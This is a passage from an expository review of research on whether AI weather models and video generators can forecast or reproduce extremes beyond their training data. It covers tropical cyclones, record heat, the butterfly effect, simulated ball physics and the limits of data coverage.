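When the researchers started the third version from a storm already stronger than its training examples, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of its forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Yet on global weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones, it scored about as well as the network trained on everything, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

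The training data for this version still included low pressures from deep storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. What the network learned from storms outside the tropics did not carry over to tropical cyclones, but what it learned from tropical cyclones did carry over between oceans, where they work in the same way. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, the network trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the one trained on all the data.

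Sun and colleagues also checked the balance between wind and pressure that real cyclones approximately satisfy. Neither the complete version nor the one trained without strong storms reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The complete version forecast Category 5 storms much better, but it was not noticeably more consistent with the balance.

Newer models may do better here. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested two recent DeepMind models on cyclones from 2025. One, FGN, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes) for about 90% of 41 storms. Both models underestimated peak winds, but stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as consistently as in ECMWF's analyses (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88).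 This test is less demanding than the balance because it doesn't check whether the wind is right for a given pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues say of FGN's and GenCast's gains around cyclones: "They establish forecast skill without identifying the physical mechanisms learned."

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness without retraining any models. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for a location and calendar month. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many from the same event at neighbouring locations.

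Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the models' forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

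Part of this may have another explanation. Each of these AI models gives a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record high is 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39, so a model trained this way would not predict a record even if it had learned the odds exactly.

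Errors that grow with the margin don't require a cap either. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution and the forecasts are as good as possible, accounting for 90% of the variation. On days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, the average forecast will be 9 degrees above normal. On days 15 degrees above, it will be 13.5, so the shortfall grows from 1 degree to 1.5. This doesn't explain why HRES fell short by less, because even a single simulation drawn at random from the correct probabilities would have the same average shortfall. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on events selected by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better.

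In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the fair comparison is between forecast probabilities. They compared two newer AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For records three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 24%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

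A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. Many of its misses therefore came from bias or overconfidence, which a forecaster could adjust for afterwards. WeatherNext 2 still scored clearly better on extreme heat after this correction.

The ranking also depended on which data the forecasts were scored against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses each contain more than 600,000 cases of record heat for 2022, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI models did clearly better when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analyses, which the models had also trained on, but the results were mixed when they used ERA5. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 19% for record-breaking events.

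Even the older models may contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. This test is sensible for forecasters, who routinely correct their models, but it is a weak test of physics because a model that always gave 39 degrees when the truth was 42 could pass it.

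The newer results make it hard to argue that AI models are generally worse at forecasting extremes. They show less about whether the models can extrapolate, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, because a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else.

### What small disturbances reveal

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones, because small, fast processes such as thunderstorms amplify them and pass them on to larger scales. More precise measurements therefore bring smaller and smaller gains in forecasting time. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Selz and Craig (2023) found that the AI weather model Pangu-Weather could not simulate it. In the model, tiny disturbances grew at the same moderate rate as larger ones. In a 2026 follow-up, they found that several other kinds of AI model also lacked the effect.

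Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the absence of the butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They demonstrated this with a simulated system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, predicted those variables well but did not show the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth much like the simulated system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

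Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, shows a similar trade-off. With 24-hour steps, forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days and small disturbances grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, their growth was closer to that in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may simply be because a two-day forecast in 1-hour steps feeds the network's own errors back in 47 times. The 1-hour network also produced fine detail that is barely present in ERA5, so some of the rapid growth may be instability rather than physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like".

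Researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Physical equations quickly fail at this, for the same reason that earlier temperatures are hard to work out from later ones. A network trained on ERA5 could still usefully predict the weather 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead. It had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere, and that smoothness probably helps its forecasts. The model that forecasts best may therefore not be the one closest to the physical mechanism.

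*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that these models have learned some atmospheric physics. Hakim and Masanam started Pangu-Weather from a long-term average of the atmosphere, which never occurs as actual weather, and added simple disturbances. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the wave pattern that theory predicts. After a change to the pressure field alone, the winds adjusted towards balance within about six hours. A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if it was initially deep enough, and it did not become one when they removed the moisture from the air.

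These tests are interventions of the kind Woodward's account calls for, and a model that only replayed past weather would be unlikely to pass them. The results are compatible with FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones because the disturbances were arranged in unfamiliar ways but were not extremely strong. A network may learn how heat, moisture, wind and pressure affect one another, apply this to new arrangements, and still make errors when one of these quantities exceeds every value in its training data.

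Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to search for extreme storms. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Small changes to its starting conditions produced a storm that turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This is useful for planning, but no observed storm is available for comparison. Searching for starting conditions that lead to a chosen outcome may also find storms that result from errors in the model and could not really happen.

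### Balls that copy earlier videos

Video models allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose the law that generates the videos. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or flew along parabolas. They trained video generators on these clips, gave them the first few frames of new clips, and measured the motion in the frames they generated.

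The motion in the generated videos was almost perfect for speeds and sizes inside the training range. The errors were far larger outside that range, and bigger networks and more data from the same range barely reduced them. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar objects fell between these two results. The share of clearly unphysical videos for unseen combinations dropped from 67% to 10% when the number of combinations in the training data rose from 6 to 60.

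The errors suggest that the networks were copying the closest training example. In one experiment, the training clips showed only fast balls, some moving right and others moving left. When the researchers supplied a slow ball moving right, the generated ball sometimes reversed direction, apparently because a leftward clip was the nearest match. Colour mattered most in finding a match, followed by size, speed and shape. A ball could therefore turn into a square if the training clips had shown squares of that colour. A network that had learned the law of inertia would have kept the slow ball moving right, since the law is the same at every speed.

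These generators were trained only on simple shapes, so the results don't establish what a model trained on millions of hours of real video would do. The intervention tests on video generators are some evidence of a general representation of direction, but a network that copies similar clips could also encode direction, because direction would help it find the right clip.

### Can enough data cover every case?

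Supporters of large models can reply that all these failures come from gaps in the data. With enough coverage, every new case would lie between familiar ones, so the network would never have to extrapolate. Alet and colleagues argue similarly that training on a dedicated cyclone database "effectively bypasses the data scarcity of extreme events".

Two AI weather models predicted a storm in Dubai in April 2024 well, although it brought more rain than any in their training data for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both predicted more than 50 millimetres. Many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought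 as much rain or more, so the event was unprecedented only locally.

Sun and colleagues tested whether GraphCast had relied on similar storms elsewhere by training it further on data in which they capped the rain from those storms at 30 millimetres but left the Dubai data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still had the right winds and pressures. They conclude that GraphCast had learned from the distant storms and had not extrapolated from weaker local ones.

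The experiment rules out purely local extrapolation, but it doesn't show that GraphCast lacked a general rule linking moisture to rain. The altered data contradicted any such rule, because they paired large flows of moisture with at most 30 millimetres of rain. Further training on them would damage what the model had learned, whether that was a correct rule or a collection of remembered storms. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence on this point because it removed strong storms without altering the remaining data.

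A short record is more likely to give a model examples of rare events if it covers many places. The researchers estimate that rain as heavy as Dubai's occurs there about once in 150 years. At that rate, a 40-year record from one place has only a 23% chance of containing such an event. With 20 independent places that have similar storms, the chance that at least one record contains one is over 99%.

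This also helps explain how AI forecasting can work. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting by finding a close match in past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of data, because the whole atmosphere almost never returns to nearly the same state. AI models work with about 40 years of data, so they can't just be looking up the most similar day. They must break the weather into patterns that recur in different places and combinations. Whether a new case counts as interpolation therefore depends on which patterns a network has learned, as well as on the amount of its training data.

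A network can underpredict extreme events even when its training data includes comparable ones. GraphCast's training data included a storm outside the tropics that brought 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The five heaviest storms outside the tropics between 2020 and 2023 each brought at least 90 millimetres, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing, since networks tend to learn fine detail poorly.

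The rarest extremes may be missing from the training data for every region. If some kind of storm occurs anywhere on Earth only once in 1,000 years, a 40-year global record has a 4% chance of containing one. In 2025, Sun and colleagues suggested generating such storms with a physics-based model and adding them to the training data. This could produce an excellent forecaster, but its information about storms missing from the record would come from the equations in the physics-based model.

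A changed climate raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody can yet collect weather data from the second half of this century. Short forecasts may still be fairly accurate, because a forecast for tomorrow starts from today's measurements, which already include the warming, and conditions that are new in one region may already have occurred in a hotter one. Sun and colleagues (2025) cite work by Rackow and colleagues that found relatively robust short-term skill under climate change.

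Predicting how the climate will respond to carbon dioxide is much harder for a network trained only on past weather. Carbon dioxide and global temperature have both risen since 1979, so a network that linked warming to the calendar year could fit that record about as well as one that linked it to carbon dioxide. If emissions fell sharply, the network that relied on the calendar year would still predict the same warming.
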